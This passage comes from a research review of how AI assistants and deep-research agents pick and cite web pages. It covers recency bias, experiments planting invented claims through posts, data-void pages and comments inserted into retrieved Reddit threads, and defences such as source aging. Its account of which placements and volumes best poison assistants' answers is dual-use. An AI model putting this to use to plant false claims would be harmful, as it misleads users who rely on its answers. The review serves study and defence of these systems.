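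Some questions need newer pages. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that the number of cited pages halved with about every 39 days of page age for highly time-sensitive questions, and every 68 days for others. These half-lives describe the pages that the systems cited, not a bonus for newness in a ranking formula.

AI products also cite different kinds of site. On a separate set of electronics questions, independent media and review sites supplied 65% of Claude's sources, 57% of GPT-4o's and 41% of Google's. Social media and forums supplied 1%, 8% and 34% respectively. Review sites replace their guides every season, whereas an old forum thread can rank for years. An assistant that favours professional reviews will therefore cite newer pages even if it doesn't take dates into account. Seer Interactive also attributes the differences between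 assistants to the kinds of content they cite, not to a built-in preference for recency.

Routine updates create a similar problem. A price-comparison page may change every day because the prices do. Owners are also more likely to maintain pages that already attract readers, so being cited may lead to updates instead of the other way round.

Finally, an assistant can inherit a preference for recency from the search system that supplies its pages. If that system favours new pages, the assistant will cite them even if its own model ignores dates. Google's public results are an unlikely source of this preference, even for Gemini, which uses Google Search. Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from Google's top 50 results. An unpublished ranking could still favour new pages. Manipulators can exploit the preference whichever component causes it, but engineers need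 to identify that component to fix the problem.

Comparing pages within one website is the best way to remove the site's influence from existing data. Chen and Koudas did this for 12,038 pages about home internet. A page that was one standard deviation (a typical difference in age) older than others on its site received 5.1% fewer citations. A page with a paragraph that matched users' questions one standard deviation better received 15.5% more. The age result passed four of five checks, but failed the one that required the statistical model to keep selecting age as a useful predictor.

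This suggests that newer pages have a small advantage. The true advantage could be larger, because a page published halfway through the 90-day study had less time to collect citations. It could also be smaller, because pages on the same site still differ in subject and quality.

### A setting in ChatGPT's configuration

In *I Found It in the Code, Science Proved It in the Lab*, Yesilyurt (2025) reports finding the setting *use_freshness_scoring_profile: true* in ChatGPT's configuration files in August 2025. This single line is the most direct sign that a commercial assistant prefers pages because they are new. Yesilyurt works at Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers.

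If the setting did what its name suggests, ChatGPT gave freshness some role in scoring pages at the time. The name doesn't show the size of the bonus, its half-life, which date it used or which questions it applied to. The same files contained the setting *enable_query_intent: true*, so ChatGPT could have checked what the user wanted before applying the bonus, much as Yahoo's classifier did.

Yesilyurt argues that a question about the causes of the First World War gets the same freshness treatment as one about the news. The only evidence Yesilyurt offers is Fang's experiment, which didn't test ChatGPT's search or its detection of intent. Yesilyurt also writes that newer content beats better content up to 25% of the time, but that figure comes from pairs that human assessors had rated equally relevant.

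The setting is also more than a year old. Jiang and colleagues found more recently that newness had little effect on which retrieved pages ChatGPT cited. This is consistent with the setting, because a freshness score could affect which pages are retrieved, before ChatGPT chooses which to cite.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published test has yet measured how changing only a page's date affects live assistants across many topics. Such a test would need two pages on each topic, because an assistant will probably cite the only page on a topic whatever its date. Researchers could invent harmless topics and write two equally good pages on each, with a different marker in each page. They would toss a coin to decide which page got the newer date. If newness doesn't matter, the assistant should cite the newer page first about half the time.

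This design removes the confounders in the marketing data. Both pages answer the same question, the researchers can put them on similar sites, and neither changes during the test. Random instability in the assistant adds noise to the result but doesn't favour either page.

The test would have to separate a page's stated date from its real age. Changing the stated date would show whether a publisher can benefit from a false one. Publishing two undated pages months apart would show whether the search system has its own record of age and favours newer pages.

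The number of topics matters most when testing for this preference. Under standard statistical assumptions, about 200 topics would be enough to reliably detect a 60–40 preference for the newer page, and about 800 would be enough for a 55–45 preference. Repeating questions about the same topic can't replace adding topics, because the answers aren't independent, but repetition is still necessary because answers vary so much from run to run. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends starting with seven or eight repetitions, three to five wordings of each question, and several assistants and dates. It also recommends counting the answers for which the assistant didn't search. In one study it cites, ChatGPT didn't search in 57.8% of repetitions, so a preference among search results could not have affected those answers.

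The researchers should also include both topics where a page's age matters and topics where it shouldn't. Users want new pages about yesterday's storm, but a preference for new pages would be a weakness on a question about the boiling point of a metal. In a further round, the researchers could make the newer page progressively worse until the assistant stopped choosing it. This would show how bad a page can be and still be chosen because it is new, which none of the existing evidence measures.

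## Whether it takes many pages or one well-placed page

An assistant has to find a page before the page's date or quality can matter, and it finds pages on some sites far more readily than on others. Crawlers visit large sites constantly, search engines rank those sites well, and assistants cite a few of them repeatedly. Many of these sites also let anyone post, so a person who publishes there immediately gains a standing that a new website may need years to earn. On this view, one post on a popular platform can succeed where twenty posts on an obscure blog fail, because the assistant never retrieves anything from the blog.

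Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and at New York University Abu Dhabi tested parts of this argument in 2026. Both teams put invented material on the live web and then asked commercial assistants about it.

### Sites that assistants cite and anyone can use

Liu and colleagues at Fudan first examined which sites AI assistants cite. In March 2026 they put 120 questions, in English and Chinese, to ten assistants: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese products. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites.

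Some assistants relied on very few sites. The 20 sites that Baidu's Wenxin cited most received 70.8% of its citations, while DeepSeek's top 20 received only 20.5%. Ownership seems to matter too, as sites belonging to Baidu received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other assistants. ByteDance's Doubao favoured ByteDance's sites to a similar degree. On average, two assistants shared only six or seven of their top 20 sites, so publishing on a site that one assistant cites often may not help a page get cited by another.

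The researchers then tried to open accounts and publish harmless posts on 22 platforms behind frequently cited sites. On 15 of them, the barriers to both registering and posting were low or moderate. On 18, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Liu and colleagues call this a "citation–governance gap", where an assistant repeatedly cites a site but a separate company with few restrictions on new users decides what appears there.

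The gap is narrower than these counts suggest. Open platforms also host official channels and established writers, and the researchers didn't check who had written the cited pages. Reddit, for example, received 572 citations, but many of its communities require a posting history and remove newcomers' posts.

### Nine posts on each topic

For their first publishing experiment, Liu and colleagues chose nine sites that the assistants favoured and wrote three articles for each, one on each of three topics, making 27 in total. Each article contained invented phrases or numbers as markers to show whether an answer had drawn on it. The researchers then questioned all ten assistants daily for a week.

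| Topic | Assistants that cited a post | Citation rate after first citation | Answers repeating a marker after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented engineering protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| An invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

The percentages overstate how often the posts were cited, because they leave out every answer from before an assistant first cited a post and every assistant that never cited one. Over the whole week, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited a post. If each topic accounted for about a third of the answers, the citation rates were roughly 39% for the protocol, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the programmers.

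People had already written a great deal about AI and programmers, so the low rate there fits the view that missing coverage is the real weakness. The keyboard is harder to explain, since it was as new to the web as the protocol. Perhaps the type of question made the difference. The researchers asked about the keyboard as a shopper would, and many pages help shoppers choose a keyboard, so existing pages may have covered the decision even though they didn't cover the product. Liu and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the topic, the competing pages and the type of question all changed together.

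A follow-up used ten more invented topics, including a snack shop and a theme park, with only three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics produced a citation or a marker, and 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a post. That isn't far below the protocol's 39% with nine posts. The comparison is loose, because the topics differed and the researchers used the three sites that had worked best, but it gives little reason to think the other six posts achieved much.

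### Adding posts on one site

To test the effect of the number of articles directly, the researchers published between one and 20 articles on Sohu, a Chinese web portal, about each of six invented products. They counted how often the ten assistants cited those articles. The last two columns are calculated from these counts.

| Posts | Citations | Citations per post | Gain per post since the previous row |
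|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 | – |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Twenty times as many posts brought 5.3 times as many citations, so more posts seem to help, with diminishing returns overall. But the last column doesn't decline steadily. It appears that the second post added 37 citations, the next three added little more than one each, and the final five added six each. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would produce this pattern.

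The more likely cause is that each row describes a different product, which the researchers wrote about at a different time. The single post was about a backpack and the pair was about a helmet, and the helmet posts may have been easier for the assistants to retrieve. The ten follow-up topics show how much a topic can matter, since each had three posts but the number of answers citing them ranged from 0 to 122 out of 210. Even excluding the topic with no citations, the highest count was 2.6 times the lowest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their result an association. They avoided adding posts to a single topic over time because the earlier posts would have been in the search index longer. Testing several topics with each number of posts would have been a better solution.

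The test also counted links instead of answers, so an answer that cited three of the posts added three to the total. The researchers put five questions about each product to ten assistants, which makes 50 answers per product if they asked each question once. The single post would then have appeared in 24 of those answers, and 20 posts could have raised that to 50 at most. More links may make a false claim look better supported, but they don't necessarily bring it to more people.

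Grok's citations rose with each increase in the number of posts, Doubao's and Wenxin's peaked at 15 posts, and Google's AI cited only the products with the fewest posts. ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any of the products.

### Matched articles on different sites

The researchers tested the effect of placement using five obscure travel destinations. They wrote two articles about each, with the same structure and length, and published one on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site that the assistants rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the assistants picked up the article on the often-cited site first. If the site made no difference, this would happen about once in 32 tries.

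Liu and colleagues then kept adding posts on the neglected sites. The most successful site, which had received three of the 17,211 citations in the original survey, needed 20 posts before an assistant cited one. The least successful, a WordPress blog that the researchers hosted themselves, had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts.

This is the best evidence that placement can matter more than the number of posts, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which says one well-placed article has more "citation impact" than over 20 posts elsewhere. The test measured how many posts it took for one to appear at all. It didn't compare how many answers the article and the posts went on to affect.

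The articles in each pair also made different claims. The paper describes these claims as counterbalanced across the sites, but in its list of markers the favoured site has the flattering description of the destination in all five cases, and the neglected site has the pollution, toxic gas or high prices. Assistants may be more likely to repeat pleasant claims when someone asks about a holiday. This could have affected which article appeared first, but it is very unlikely to have kept 40 posts out of every answer for a week.

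### How soon posts appear and how long they last

A one-week test favours sites that crawlers visit often. In the first experiment, Doubao cited the invented protocol within a day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. A site that crawlers rarely visit might have done better with more time.

A page also loses part of its bonus for newness before it is discovered. With the 14-day half-life in Grofsky's formula, a page that an assistant finds after five days has lost 22% of its bonus, and with a three-day half-life it would have lost 68%. A strong preference for new pages therefore adds to the advantage of sites that crawlers visit every few minutes, so part of the apparent effect of placement could be an effect of newness.

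Doubao's daily citations of the protocol rose as the posts got older, reaching 34 on the tenth day. If Doubao had cited the posts mainly because they were new, the count should have peaked early and then fallen. But the search index may have added more of the posts over those ten days, which would hide such a decline.

On the eleventh day the researchers deleted all 27 articles. Citations fell but didn't stop. Doubao kept citing the protocol articles on each of the test's four remaining days. Citations of the opinion articles disappeared within a day, while those of the keyboard articles moved from Qwen to Doubao and another Chinese assistant, Yuanbao. Liu and colleagues think that saved copies and slow index updates are responsible. A platform therefore can't count on deletion to remove a false post from answers, and a manipulator may not need to keep posts online for long.

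The fastest result came from the $14 purchase mentioned earlier, for posts about an invented medical imaging technique called PedoSAT. The researchers paid at 6:16 pm, and 28 minutes later the vendor had published 13 posts. By 7:44 pm, Doubao was citing one of the Sohu posts and repeating its markers.

The vendor used accounts that had already posted about unrelated businesses. This probably explains how it could publish four posts on Toutiao, which requires at least 1,000 followers and was therefore closed to the researchers' new accounts. So a manipulator can pay a vendor to post from established accounts instead of building up its own.

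The purchase shows that the whole process can take under 90 minutes, but not why it worked. The posts were minutes old, there were 13 of them, most were on favoured sites, and nothing else about PedoSAT existed. It was also a single purchase, and only one assistant cited the posts within the hour.

### One page on an old or a new domain

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, the Abu Dhabi team of Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 claims that they expected assistants to find little or nothing about, and published one page about each. One page explained why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were always red. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected 504 answers.

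In 31% of the answers, the assistant cited the page, used its content without a citation, or listed it as a source. A single page can therefore be enough when there is little competition, as the BBC reporter's hot-dog test had suggested. The success rate depended heavily on where the page was:

| Host | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domain over six years old, with links from other sites | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
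| A new domain whose pages the researchers submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| A new domain whose pages they did not submit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Guerra and colleagues give the old domain an odds ratio of 17.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Here the baseline is an average of all three kinds of host, including the one that never succeeded, which makes the figure look larger. Compared only with the submitted new domains, the old domain's odds of success were about five times as high (17.5 divided by 3.43).

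The results for the unsubmitted pages suggest that much of the advantage comes from being discovered. Both groups of new domains used GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and the main difference was that only one group was submitted to Google. Submission raised the success rate from 0 to 29%. The researchers couldn't track crawlers on GitHub, so they don't know whether any visited the unsubmitted pages. It is also unclear whether any crawler found the WordPress blog in the Fudan test. If none did, 40 posts had no more chance than one, and the result doesn't show how an assistant would rank them.

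The old domain's further advantage over the submitted new ones is harder to interpret, because the old domain also had links from other sites, existing pages and automatic indexing. Most of the overall advantage came from Gemini. The new domains did slightly better with ChatGPT, 43% against 38%, although each figure is based on only about 20 claims.

How the pages were written seems to have mattered much less. Most of them included features that earlier research had linked to citations, such as statistics and an opening summary. Ten pages had none of these features, and the analysis found no significant difference in their odds of being cited. It could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not a smaller effect.

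### Breaking news and requests for newer pages

Each of the 56 claims followed one of the five types of data void that Golebiewski and boyd described. The table gives the share of answers in which the page appeared, calculated from the results for individual pages, and the odds ratio adjusted for the other factors.

| Type of void | Pages | Success rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 49% | 3.57 |
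| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33% | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 29% | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 27% | 0.74 |
| Problematic queries | 11 | 19% | 0.29 |

Only breaking news and problematic queries differed reliably from the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that breaking-news pages may benefit from being recent and linked to a real event, but say they can't identify the cause.

The pages' actual age is an unlikely explanation, because all 56 had been online for the same 25 days. The date printed on the page is a more likely one, because only the instructions for breaking-news pages asked for a date matching the event, along with an author and a location. The event itself may also have led the assistants to search for more recent material. Any of these could have helped, but the experiment changed them all at once.

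Manipulators' pages about outdated terms succeeded slightly less often than average, even though a strong preference for new pages should help manipulators especially with such terms. These pages had to compete with pages about the original meaning, which may have matched the search better.

In another test, the neutral questions also asked the assistants to prioritise "newer discussions". The invented pages then appeared in 57 of 168 answers, up from 52, and ChatGPT's total didn't change. This was a weak test of a recency preference, because an assistant can't prefer a newer page if it has found only one page. Adding two phrases from the invented page to the question raised the total more, to 65.

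### A short comment on an old page

A manipulator doesn't always have to create a page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell studied what happens when someone adds a comment to a page that assistants already retrieve. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report from the results. They found that differently worded questions on a topic often led an agent to the same Reddit thread or YouTube video. One agent retrieved the same video for 11 different questions comparing products.

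The researchers posted nothing online. They intercepted the search results of three open-source agents and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. The table shows how many of the resulting reports mentioned it:

| Pages with added text | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Three pages | 41% | 46% | 33% |
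| All retrieved pages from one forum | 41% | 51% | 20% |

Altering one page produced most of the effect. Altering two more raised the share of reports that mentioned an invented name by 9 to 11 percentage points, and extending the attack to a whole forum raised it further for only one of the three agents. No report mentioned an invented name unless the search had returned an altered page. The search returned at least one altered page in 57 to 76% of runs when one page was altered and in 66 to 88% when three were, so the extra pages helped the attack mainly by making the agent more likely to see one.

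This evidence separates the effect of placement from the effect of a page's age better than either live experiment does, because the added text benefits from the existing position of a thread that may be years old. A ranking bonus based on the thread's original date would not help the added text, though one based on the latest update might.

The percentages probably overstate the risk in practice. The researchers chose their pages from the agents' search records, which an outsider wouldn't have for a commercial product. They also assumed the search engine would include the new comment in the short extract it shows with each result. In a more demanding test, they added a longer text to the end of full Reddit threads, on three pages per topic, and 18 to 31% of reports mentioned the invented name. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Commercial agents also differ in how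 much they rely on user-generated sites, which supplied 12% of the citations in Gemini's deep-research reports but only three of OpenAI's 748.

A real comment would also have to survive moderation. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a Reddit community about biohacking that banned discussion of peptides because sellers had posted so much disguised advertising. Reddit told the outlet that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years. Zhang and colleagues responded to such coverage by testing 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, planting a recommendation for a supplement that doesn't exist. The fake supplement appeared in 10% of the agent's reports. The altered text reached the agent in only 21.5% of runs, so exposure was again the main limit.

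### What happens when source and repetition conflict

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 language models with downloadable weights generally favoured facts attributed to government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The researchers gave each model two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product and asked which was right. They then attached an invented source to each fact and measured how much the model's choice shifted. This more controlled experiment contradicts Zhang's statement to 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same.

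However, Schuster and colleagues could reverse these preferences by repeating the claim from the less credible source. The number of pages can therefore still matter after an assistant has retrieved them, even if they were retrieved because of their good position. The test named every source clearly and made the model choose between two answers, whereas a real assistant may see only a web address and can report that sources disagree.

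### An experiment to separate date, number and host

Present evidence suggests that one page is often enough if a search engine has indexed it and little else covers the subject. Additional pages help less than the first, and a good position can matter more than having 20 or even 40 posts in a poor one. The effect of newness has been tested less than that of page count or position. Neither live experiment compared pages that differed only in date, so a bias towards new pages could have contributed to many of the successes undetected.

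A factorial experiment could separate these influences by testing every combination of them. As in the test of dates described earlier, researchers would invent harmless topics and publish a competing sound page about each. They would then assign each topic at random to one of eight combinations:

| Factor | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published three months ago | Published last week |
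| Number | One page | Ten differently worded pages |
| Host | New website, submitted to search engines | Site that assistants often cite |

All the topics would contribute to all three comparisons. With 320 topics, researchers could compare 160 that had new pages with 160 that had old ones, and use the same 320 to compare the number of pages and the sites hosting them. Under standard statistical assumptions, that would be enough to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of topics on which an assistant repeats the planted claim. Researchers could also test whether one factor's effect depends on another, for instance whether newness helps only on sites that crawlers visit often. Detecting a 15-point difference between effects would take about four times as many topics.

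The Fudan and Abu Dhabi results suggest some precautions. The researchers should confirm that search engines have indexed every page before they ask any questions, or they will mistake slow indexing for a low ranking. They should count the answers that repeat the claim rather than counting links. They would also have to publish the older pages three months early, because public platforms usually set the dates of posts automatically.

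The main objection is that this experiment would put 1,760 invented pages on the web, alongside 320 sound ones. Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to publish even one planted recommendation. Much of the design could instead run in a simulation like theirs, which would change the search results before the model reads them. Other researchers have already used the necessary methods. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) gave models news stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names, which isolates the source's influence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) independently varied the position each of several sources took, to estimate how much each one influenced the answer.

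A simulation would leave out crawling and indexing, which seem to give a well-placed page much of its advantage. Researchers could study both on the live web with far fewer pages, by publishing one harmless page on each of several kinds of site and recording when each page first appears in an assistant's results.

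## Whether new sources can be discounted without losing the news

In the Abu Dhabi trial, pages on a six-year-old domain appeared in answers more often than pages on new domains, so some search systems may already favour older sites. Source aging would make this a deliberate rule by withholding full ranking weight from a site or account until it had existed for some time.

Discounting new sources can protect against someone flooding a subject with sites set up quickly and cheaply, but it may also hide fresh reports from an eyewitness or a new local newspaper whose site is also new. A system can avoid much of this conflict between safety and freshness by treating the age of a page separately from the age of its source.

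### A bonus that a site earns gradually

A newspaper that is a century old can publish a page this morning. A system can give that page the full bonus for newness while giving very little to a page from a site that opened last week. One simple method is to multiply the bonus in Grofsky's formula by the site's age as a share of 90 days, up to a maximum of 1:

bonus = 0.30 × 0.5^(page age / 14) × min(1, site age / 90)

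The 90 days are an illustration. A page published today on a ten-day-old domain would get 0.30 × 10/90, or about 0.03. The table shows what a page published today would need in order to match the excellent year-old page from the earlier example, which has a similarity of 0.90 and a score of 0.63.

| Age of the site | Bonus for a page published today | Similarity needed to match the old page |
|---|---|---|
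| 1 day | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| 10 days | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 30 days | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 60 days | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 90 days or more | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Without source aging, a mediocre new page with a similarity of 0.60 beat the old page on the day it appeared. With source aging, such a page can't win until its site is 63 days old. Filling a new site with pages and waiting doesn't work, because each page's bonus halves every two weeks while the site's weight is still rising. The bonus for a page published on the site's first day peaks at about 0.025, about 20 days later. The publisher would have to keep the site going for two months and then publish again.

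This version of the rule takes away a bonus but adds no penalty, so a page on a new site keeps its similarity score and still comes first if nothing else matches the question. Readers can therefore still find the only account of an obscure event, but source aging does little about data voids. Multiplying the whole score by 10/90 would be much harsher, because even a brand-new page that matched the question perfectly would score only 0.11, and the ten-day-old site would in effect disappear from the results.

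### How much a 90-day wait would catch

Records of malicious websites suggest roughly how many bad sites the rule would affect. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and were flagged by at least five of its scanners. They judged that attackers had registered 89% of these domains themselves. Where the registration date was known, 7.4% of the attackers' domains were no more than a day old at first detection, and 29.9% no more than a week old. The median age was 60 days, and one in ten was older than 403 days.

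Under the 90-day rule, the domains caught within a week would have received at most 8% of the normal bonus. But half of all the domains were at least 60 days old, so they would have received at least two-thirds of it. A wait long enough to affect nine in ten of the domains would also hold back legitimate new sites for over a year.

These ages may understate how effective the rule could be, because a site may operate for weeks before a scanner notices it. They may also overstate its effectiveness, because Mashood and Nabeel assumed that any domain at least three years old was a hijacked legitimate site, and so would have missed attackers who had held a domain for that long. Most importantly, the scanners look for phishing and malware, and people who publish articles to influence assistants may behave differently.

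Waiting is also cheap. Research cited in Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes* (2026) found that each dollar off the registration fee led to 49% more malicious domains, so attackers are sensitive to price. But a year's registration often costs less than $10, and leaving a domain unused for the first 90 days doesn't raise the fee. An operator who buys in bulk can keep a stock of domains ready. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, the largest group of malicious domains registered through one company on one day contained 2,168 domains.

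### Google's signals from a page's history

Google considered these problems in a 2005 international patent application, *Information retrieval based on historical data*. The application lists several ways to estimate when a page began: the date the search engine first indexed the page, the date it first found a link to the page, or the domain's registration date. The search engine could then raise or lower the page's score according to its age.

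The application also covers how quickly a page gains links. A recent page might deserve a higher score than a ten-year-old page with 100 links if it is gaining links faster. But a spammer who buys or exchanges links could produce the same sudden jump as a legitimate site. Google's example of a legitimate jump is the website of the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, which might gain many links within days of an outbreak such as SARS.

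In a patent application, Google proposed limiting how far a page's rank could rise within a set period. Government sites, web directories and pages with a long record of high rank could have a looser limit or none, and the search engine could check whether news articles or discussion groups mentioned the page. Google also proposed treating some domain registration details as warning signs. Owners of valuable domains often pay for several years in advance, while spammers rarely use a throwaway domain for more than a year.

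Google's patent application is a precedent for the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea works, because it reports no tests or error rates. A company may also never use what it patents. The application shows that growth alone can't separate news from spam, since Google had to add exceptions for sites it already trusted.

### Filters on new domains and whom they hit

Security companies have gone further and advised customers to block new domains outright. Palo Alto Networks recommends blocking them for 32 days after registration. Its research team, Unit 42, explains why in *Newly Registered Domains* (2019), which reports that over 70% of new domains were "malicious", "suspicious" or "not safe for work". However, the suspicious group included parked domains and sites with too little content to judge. Only 1.27% of new domains were malicious, so following the advice would block about 78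 other domains for every malicious one.

More recent figures for malicious domains are higher. According to *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by the consulting firm Interisle, people registered nearly 85 million domains in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .top. By mid-May 2026, 10% of them were on blocklists, and Interisle estimates that bad actors may have bought 20%. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* objects that Interisle counts every listing on the blocklists it uses and so mixes different measurements. But even if the 20% is right, a filter on all new domains would affect four legitimate ones for every bad one.

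A domain's age is a crude signal because abuse rates vary widely by domain type. Domain Name Wire reports that 4.9% of the .com domains registered in 2025 ended up on blocklists, compared with 35% of .top domains and 63% of .mobi domains. A system could use a domain's ending to make some new sites wait longer than others. *PREDATOR* (2016) tested a method that judged .com and .net domains only by how people registered them, looking for signs such as bursts of registrations and similar names. It detected 70% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.35% of legitimate ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 new domains were malicious, it would catch 70 of them and wrongly flag about three legitimate ones. A filter that blocked every new domain would catch all 100 but also block 900 legitimate ones. The *PREDATOR* results are a decade old, and attackers may have since learned to register domains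 less conspicuously.

Filters also make mistakes that can go unreported for months. *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied complaints to a large security vendor whose detectors flag 1.6 million domains a day. Between 2019 and 2024, customers filed 123,491 reports of wrongly blocked domains, and the vendor accepted 98% of them. These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. Half of the complaints arrived more than 120 days after detection, by which time a site under the 90-day rule would already have its full weight.

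Many of the wrongly blocked domains belonged to small businesses, some of which had cleaned up a hacked site. Exempting domains on lists of popular sites would have prevented at most 38% of the errors. Source aging could produce similar mistakes that are even harder to notice. Someone may complain about a blocked page, but a small publisher can't know that an assistant ranked its page eleventh instead of third.

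### Checking whether a page is really new

Source aging limits the bonus that a site can earn, but the system still needs the right date for each page. A page can't be newer than the first copy a crawler made of it. If a crawler saved a page in March and the page now carries today's date, the system can use the March date. If the system always uses the older of the stated date and the first-crawl date, a false date can only make a page look older, which earns no bonus.

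But publishers do make real updates to old pages, and the system should reward them. The Google application suggests storing a compact fingerprint of each page's text, designed so that similar pages have similar fingerprints. A large change in the fingerprint means much of the text has changed. The search engine could ignore changes to dates, advertisements and navigation menus, so printing a new date on an old article would have no effect. The fingerprint could also reveal that a "new" page is an old one at a different address.

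The amount of changed text is an imperfect measure of an update. Correcting a telephone number changes only a few characters but may make the page current, while a language model can reword every sentence without adding a fact. A bonus based on the amount of changed text could therefore go to a manipulator instead of an honest publisher who deserved it.

AI companies could compare a page with its earlier versions if they kept old copies. Chen and colleagues found that the programs that fetch pages for the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs never checked with the server whether a page had changed since their last visit. They requested the whole page again each time, so the companies would have the full text to compare.

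Even when a page's date is honest, software can fail to extract it correctly. In a June 2026 test on 1,000 web pages, htmldate, an open-source tool that extracts publication dates, was 86% accurate in its fast mode and 90% in its thorough mode. Five other tools were 54 to 68% accurate. The test should have been fairly easy, because it included only pages whose date a reader can clearly determine, according to htmldate's documentation. Most of the pages were in German, so accuracy on other languages may differ.

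If a page has no trustworthy date, software can try to estimate one from its wording. In *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012) removed the dates from texts and compared the remaining vocabulary with that of biographies from different periods. The median error was 17 years for the publication dates of short stories and 22 years for the midpoints of people's lives in Wikipedia biographies. These texts covered centuries or millennia, so errors on modern news should be smaller.

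But even good estimates of a page's date are too coarse for a short half-life. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on time-related questions, describes methods that usually give only a year or month. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) likewise tested a newer language model on dating news articles by year and by month. With a 14-day half-life, dating a page one month too early would remove 77% of its bonus. Wording is more useful for setting the earliest possible date, since a page that mentions an event must be from after that event. This can expose a backdated page, but not an old page that somebody has updated with a reference to this week's news to make it look new.

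### Favouring new pages only where age matters

A system can also reduce the problem by giving no bonus on subjects where newness doesn't matter. Yahoo's classifier made this choice for each query. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, instead used a separate rate of decay for each type of fact. Their system weights a stored fact as follows:

weight = reliability of source × match with question × e^(−β × age)

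If β is 0, age has no effect, and the larger β is, the faster a fact loses weight. The researchers compared this method with ignoring dates and with a simple preference for the newest facts. In two collections of political events, they measured how high the right answer ranked, on a scale where 1 means always first:

| Collection | Dates ignored | Newest facts preferred | Best single β |
|---|---|---|---|
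| ICEWS14, 7,535 queries | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.608 |
| GDELT, 330,827 queries | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.293 |

The simple preference for newness scored lower than ignoring dates in both collections, and in GDELT it nearly halved the score. It also reduced accuracy when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 897 questions about news from five retrieved passages, from 45.0% when the system ignored dates to 38.1% when it favoured recent passages. Accuracy rose to 48.8% when the system had access to the time period each question was about and favoured passages from around then.

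A real system has to work out that time for itself. The researchers' software could do so for only 37.8% of the questions, and accuracy using that software was 45.9%, barely better than ignoring dates. They consider this the main obstacle to using the method in practice.

The best β was 0 for diagnoses in the records of 100 hospital patients, 0.05 for laboratory results and 10 for the political events in ICEWS14. This order makes sense because a diagnosis often stays true for years, while a political situation can change within days. But the range shouldn't be taken literally, because the rates seem to depend on each collection and how it measures time. GDELT also consists largely of political events, yet its best β was 0.3. The best β is also hard to guess. Syed and colleagues suggest that vital signs, such as heart rate, might need a β of about 5, but the best value in their test was 0.001.

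None of these tests included a page written to manipulate the ranking. Still, a β close to 0 would help against the floods that exploit outdated terms and other quiet subjects, because a new page there would get no advantage over a good older one. On fast-moving subjects, the same method would strengthen the preference for new pages, so it can't replace source aging there.

### Old domains and established accounts

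A patient attacker can use an old domain. *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021) describes how the SolarWinds hackers, who spread malware through a software company's updates, registered a domain in 2018 and left it almost unused for two years. Traffic to it rose about 165-fold after the attack began. The researchers looked for other domains that suddenly became busy after months or years of little traffic, and found about 26,000 a day in September 2021.

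They report that 3.8% of these old domains were malicious, three times the 1.27% for new domains. The comparison is unfair because they counted an old domain as malicious if any scanner on VirusTotal had flagged it, while the earlier figure for new domains came only from the company's own categories. Even so, an old registration date clearly doesn't guarantee that a domain is safe.

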